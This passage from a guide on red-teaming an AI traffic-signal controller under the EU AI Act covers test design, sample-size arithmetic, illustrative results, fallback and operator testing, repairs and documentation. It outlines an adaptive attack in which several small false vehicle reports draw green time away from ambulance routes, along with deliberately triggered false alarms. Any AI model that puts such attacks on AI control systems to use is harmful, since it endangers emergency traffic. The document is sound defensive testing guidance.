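| Service lost to false alarms | Extra waiting when the fallback starts without an attack | Under 150 vehicle-hours a month |

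A single conflicting green or short clearance on the lights fails the whole system, whatever the other results.

The excess rate needs an attack-free baseline because ambulances also get stuck in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues' control-room benchmark likewise counts unsafe actions that occur without an attack as baseline behaviour. Severity needs its own line because an average can hide one very long delay among many short ones.

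In some sessions nobody notices the attack, and leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is. The team records the time to detection in those sessions as "longer than the session" and reports the median across all sessions.

### Run ordinary faults, recorded attacks, then adaptive attacks

The team begins with problems that nobody causes deliberately, such as a dead detector, a frozen data feed, snow or a crowd leaving a stadium. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls resistance to such conditions non-adversarial robustness, which Article 15 of the Act treats separately from resistance to attack. These tests come first because they are cheap and because a controller that can't cope with a broken detector isn't ready for an attacker.

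In this example they reveal one fault. When the data feed freezes, the AI keeps using the last reports and gives green time to a queue that has already cleared. The vendor fixes this by making the AI ignore reports more than 30 seconds old. Without the fix, the team might later have mistaken this fault for the result of a clever attack.

The team next replays 40 recorded false-report attacks, mostly crude ones that claim as many vehicles as possible. In the Cologne simulation described earlier, crude reports caused as much delay as sophisticated ones. Here the vendor has added a filter that rejects reports of queues growing impossibly fast. The excess rate is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.7, so the controller passes.

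The adaptive testers then spend their six weeks on this particular controller and filter. They find that several small false queues, each plausible alone, can together draw green time away from the route an ambulance needs. After they choose their best attack, the team freezes it along with the AI and the filter, and tests them on simulated mornings that neither the vendor nor the testers have used before.

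### Work out the sample size and the interval

The team runs each simulated morning twice with the same traffic demand, once with the attack and once without. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number that are unsafe only under attack, and c the number that are unsafe only without it. Then

excess = (b − c) ÷ n

and the 95% interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n.

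The team wants this margin to be about 2 points, so that a controller with a measured excess of up to 1 point can meet the 3-point pass mark. A short trial suggests that the two runs will have different outcomes in about 6% of pairs. Ignoring the small last term under the square root, the number of pairs needed is

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.06 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 576,

which the team rounds up to 600. The illustrative results are:

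| | Unsafe without attack | Safe without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe under attack | 6 | 48 |
| Safe under attack | 6 | 540 |

Under attack, 54 of the 600 mornings are unsafe (9%), compared with 12 without it (2%). The excess is (48 − 6) ÷ 600, or 7 points, and the margin is

1.96 × √(54 − 42²/600) ÷ 600 ≈ 2.3 points.

The interval therefore runs from 4.7 to 9.3 points, and the controller clearly fails. On six mornings the attack helped the ambulance, because the false reports happened to shift green time towards it.

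With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would have run from about 1 to 13 points, so the team couldn't have told whether the true excess was above or below the pass mark. The mornings also have to differ in demand, weather and ambulance route, because 600 near-copies of one morning contain much less information than 600 different ones.

Testers should also fix the method of calculation in advance, even for a test with no failures. For 0 failures in 174 trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.7% on the failure rate. Xia reports 2.1% for the same result, which matches a stricter two-sided calculation. The difference could decide whether a controller passes if the maximum allowed failure rate is 2%.

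### Why 9% is not a failure rate on the street

The 9% applies to mornings when a particular attacker, with six weeks to prepare, attacks and an ambulance needs to cross the area. How often the city would have an unsafe morning also depends on how often someone attacks.

The number of unsafe mornings the attack adds in a year depends on how often someone uses it. If someone attacks on 20 mornings, a 7-percentage-point excess would add 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 unsafe mornings. Nobody can estimate the number of attacks from a simulator, and that number may rise if attackers learn that the method works. By contrast, the timing of part failures in a pressure trip doesn't depend on when a failure would do the most harm.

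A real attacker could also succeed more than 9% of the time, for example by waiting for the day of a marathon or finding a weakness that the testers missed in six weeks. The city therefore shouldn't multiply the figure by the cost of an accident or compare it with a safety integrity level. It can use the figure to compare two versions of the controller, provided the testers get the same access and budget for each.

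### Test the fallback and the operators

The city has two fallbacks, the fixed-time plan and the flashing lights. On the bench, testers stop the AI during an attack, cut its data feed, and have an operator switch it off. Each time, the controller should finish the current phase, allow the full clearance time and then start the fixed-time plan. Testers also check that neighbouring junctions change over without sending traffic into each other's queues.

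The conflict monitor needs its own test. Under Toronto Transportation's *Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012), technicians check it against every conflicting combination of lights at the junction. Some lights appear only in particular signal plans, so technicians may have to run several plans to reach them all. This matters more with AI, which might choose a phase that the old timetable rarely used, so the bench test should cover every phase the AI can select.

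The monitor has limits that no attack test will reveal. Jefferson County notes that strong winds or a collision can turn a signal head so that drivers on the wrong road see it. The city has to find turned signal heads by inspection.

Testers also need to know which flash pattern to expect when the controller malfunctions. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, the Texas transport department's guidance, says malfunction flash should be red in every direction. The design Iteris describes flashes yellow on all sides. The city should test for the pattern its national rules require, then simulate how an ambulance gets through a junction with its lights flashing that way.

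Twelve operators each work one 30-minute session with an attack at the training console, mixed in with other sessions without one. Seven notice the attack, after 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12 minutes, and five never do. The average for those who notice is about 7 minutes, but the median for all twelve is 10.5 minutes, more than twice the pass mark.

In the simulator, the attack usually delays the ambulance within six minutes, and only three operators had noticed the attack by then. The city can still rely on operators to limit gridlock, which builds more slowly, but it shouldn't rely on them to protect an ambulance.

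### Fix the weakness and retest on fresh cases

Under Article 9, providers should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for what remains. They should also give users information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual to watch for false reports would therefore be a poor first response.

The vendor changes the controller so that vehicle reports can add only a few seconds of green time unless the road detectors also show a queue. It also adds an alarm that compares the two sources and, if they disagree for two minutes, switches the affected junctions to the fixed-time plan for half an hour.

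The adaptive testers get another six weeks and the details of both changes. They need the time because old attacks can make a repair look more effective than it is. Attacks chosen for the ordinary gate got 11% of unsafe requests through Xia's repaired gate, about half as many as attacks chosen for the repaired gate did.

Testing a repair on new mornings also matters, because a vendor can unintentionally tune it to familiar cases. Xia set several gates to reject 10% of safe requests on one set of cases, but the gates rejected 15% to 18% on cases not used for tuning.

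On 600 new pairs, 9 mornings are unsafe only under attack, 5 only without it, and 6 both ways. The excess under attack is 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.9, which is below the pass mark. The attack delays an ambulance by just over 2 minutes at most. The new alarm detects the attack after a median of 3 minutes, and queues recover within 20 minutes in 97% of runs. The team also repeats the ordinary tests, because a limit on vehicle reports could make the AI slower to respond to a real queue.

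Shadow running then measures the cost of false alarms. It suits this measure because the alarm compares two sources of data, and the AI doesn't need to control the lights for that. Suppose the alarm goes off wrongly in 0.5% of 15-minute periods. A 30-day month has 2,880 such periods, so there are about 14.4 false alarms, which put junctions on the fixed-time plan for 7.2 hours. If 3,000 vehicles an hour each wait 20 seconds longer, the city loses

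7.2 × 3,000 × 20 = 432,000 seconds, or 120 vehicle-hours,

which is within the limit of 150.

A more sensitive alarm would catch attacks sooner but disrupt service more. It could also help an attacker who only wants to cause delays and learns to trigger it. In the Cologne simulation, drivers waited longer with fixed-time signals than under any of the realistic attacks. The testers should therefore include deliberate false alarms among the attacks on the repaired system.

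### Put each result where someone will use it

The provider's risk-management file records the hazards and the decisions about them. The technical documentation contains the evidence, and the instructions for use contain the information the city needs. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of the technical documentation, and Article 13 lists those of the instructions. The table shows where the city's illustrative results belong.

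| Result | Risk-management file | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen feed misleads the AI | Hazard and repair | Logs from before and after the repair | Required refresh rate for vehicle reports |
| Adaptive attack, 7 points before repair and 0.7 after | Remaining risk, and why the provider accepts it | Threat model, versions, both results, reasons for the measure | Tested level, and conditions that weaken it |
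| Conflict monitor works in every phase | Reliance on separate hardware | How the AI, controller and monitor connect | How often to check the monitor |
| Five of 12 operators miss the attack | Operators not counted as protection for ambulances | Assessment of human oversight | Meaning of the alarm, and how to switch the AI off |
| False alarms cost 120 vehicle-hours a month | Trade-off between detection and delay | Alternative alarm settings and their results | Expected time on the fixed-time plan |

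The failed first result belongs in the documentation too, because Annex IV requires all test reports. If the file contained only the final passing result, readers would not see how much depends on the road detectors.

Article 9 also requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. A pass mark helps with this judgement but can't replace it. The interval still includes an excess of almost 2 points, and the provider has to decide whether that is tolerable on a road to a hospital.

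### Decide in advance when to test again

At a minimum, Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, such as a new operating system, a new software architecture or a changed purpose (Recital 128). For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

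Many changes that would help an attacker fall below that threshold, so the vendor and the city agree on their own triggers:

- If the vendor retrains the model, it repeats the ordinary tests and recorded attacks.
- If the city changes its data company, or the AI gets a new input, the adaptive testers attack that input.
- If the city alters a junction's layout or phases, technicians check the conflict monitor again and the team updates the simulator.
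- If a new kind of attack on a similar product becomes known, the testers try it within a month.
- After an incident or an unexplained alarm, the team replays the logged data on the bench.
- If none of these happens within a year, the adaptive test expires and the team repeats it.

A controller that retrains itself every night needs extra care, even if the provider has documented the retraining. Longer green lights may attract more traffic to a road, which then seems to justify making them even longer. Article 15 requires providers to address such feedback loops. An attacker could start one with a few weeks of false reports, so the vendor should compare each new version with a fixed older one before using it.

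### Divide the work and protect the findings

The vendor supplies the model, explains the defences, makes the repairs and signs the documentation. The city supplies the junction layouts, ambulance routes, operators and spare controllers. Outside testers choose the adaptive attacks and keep the unused mornings secret until the final run, so the vendor can't tune the product to them.

The Act doesn't require the city to take part in red-teaming, but the vendor can't test the operators or the junction equipment without the city. The purchase contract should therefore require the test, set a budget for it and specify who pays for a retest.

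The contract must also specify who is responsible for the vehicle reports. Under Article 26, a deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and representative only to the extent that it controls the data. If the vendor buys the reports and the city receives only the results, each could blame the other for a false report. The Act also requires the city to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. It should keep them longer if the model retrains, since a slow attack on the training data could take more than six months to show.

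Before the test, the three parties agree on how to handle the findings. The testers give the working attack only to named people at the vendor and the city. The main report describes the type of attack, the result and the repair. The vendor must include the test logs in the technical documentation, but it can keep them in a separate encrypted file that an authority may ask to see.

Article 13 requires the vendor to state in the instructions for use known circumstances that reduce security. For this controller, those include junctions without working road detectors. A public list of such junctions would help an attacker, so the vendor can state the general condition in the manual and give the list to the city in confidence.

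The testers also need protection from pressure to drop bad results. They can save a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) for each run's results file and give copies to both the vendor and the city, much as Lee and colleagues do with their simulation logs. Within an agreed time, the vendor should tell other cities that use the same product about the weakness and the repair, even if no accident has occurred.

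### Adapt the programme to other networks

The same order of tests would work for the other networks, but the choice of test environment depends on how quickly an attack does harm. A false temperature reading in a heating network may take half a day to do harm. On one hardware bench running in real time, 600 runs of 12 hours each would take 300 days, so most of them have to be done in software.

The safe fallback also differs between networks. Traffic lights can switch to flashing and a gas valve can close, but a water company can't stop its pumps for long without losing pressure. Testers of water systems should therefore treat an unnecessary shutdown as possibly unsafe, as well as a loss of service.

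In the electricity row of the table, the unsafe state, the exposed input and the feeder simulation come from Xia's experiment, which ran entirely in software. The relay, the bench and the other rows are suggestions based on how the networks work. Each utility would have to confirm that the protection exists and doesn't share a sensor with the AI.

| Network | Unsafe state | Exposed input | Independent protection | Suitable environment |
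|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Voltage above its limit after a solar release | Solar farms' reports through vendors' cloud services | Relay with its own voltage sensor | Feeder simulation with separate models for the true grid and the operator's view, then real relays on a bench |
| Water | Pressure low enough for dirty groundwater to enter | Remote tank-level readings and demand forecasts | Pressure switch that starts a standby pump | Simulation of pipes and tanks, then a small physical testbed |
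| Gas | Outlet pressure above the rating of pipes or appliances | Remote pressure readings and demand forecasts | Shut-off valve with its own pressure sensor | Gas-flow simulation connected to a real station controller, with no live gas |
| Heating | Supply temperature above the pipes' rating | Weather forecasts and remote temperature readings | Separate thermostat that cuts the heat source | Multi-day heat simulation, then a few runs with a real plant controller |
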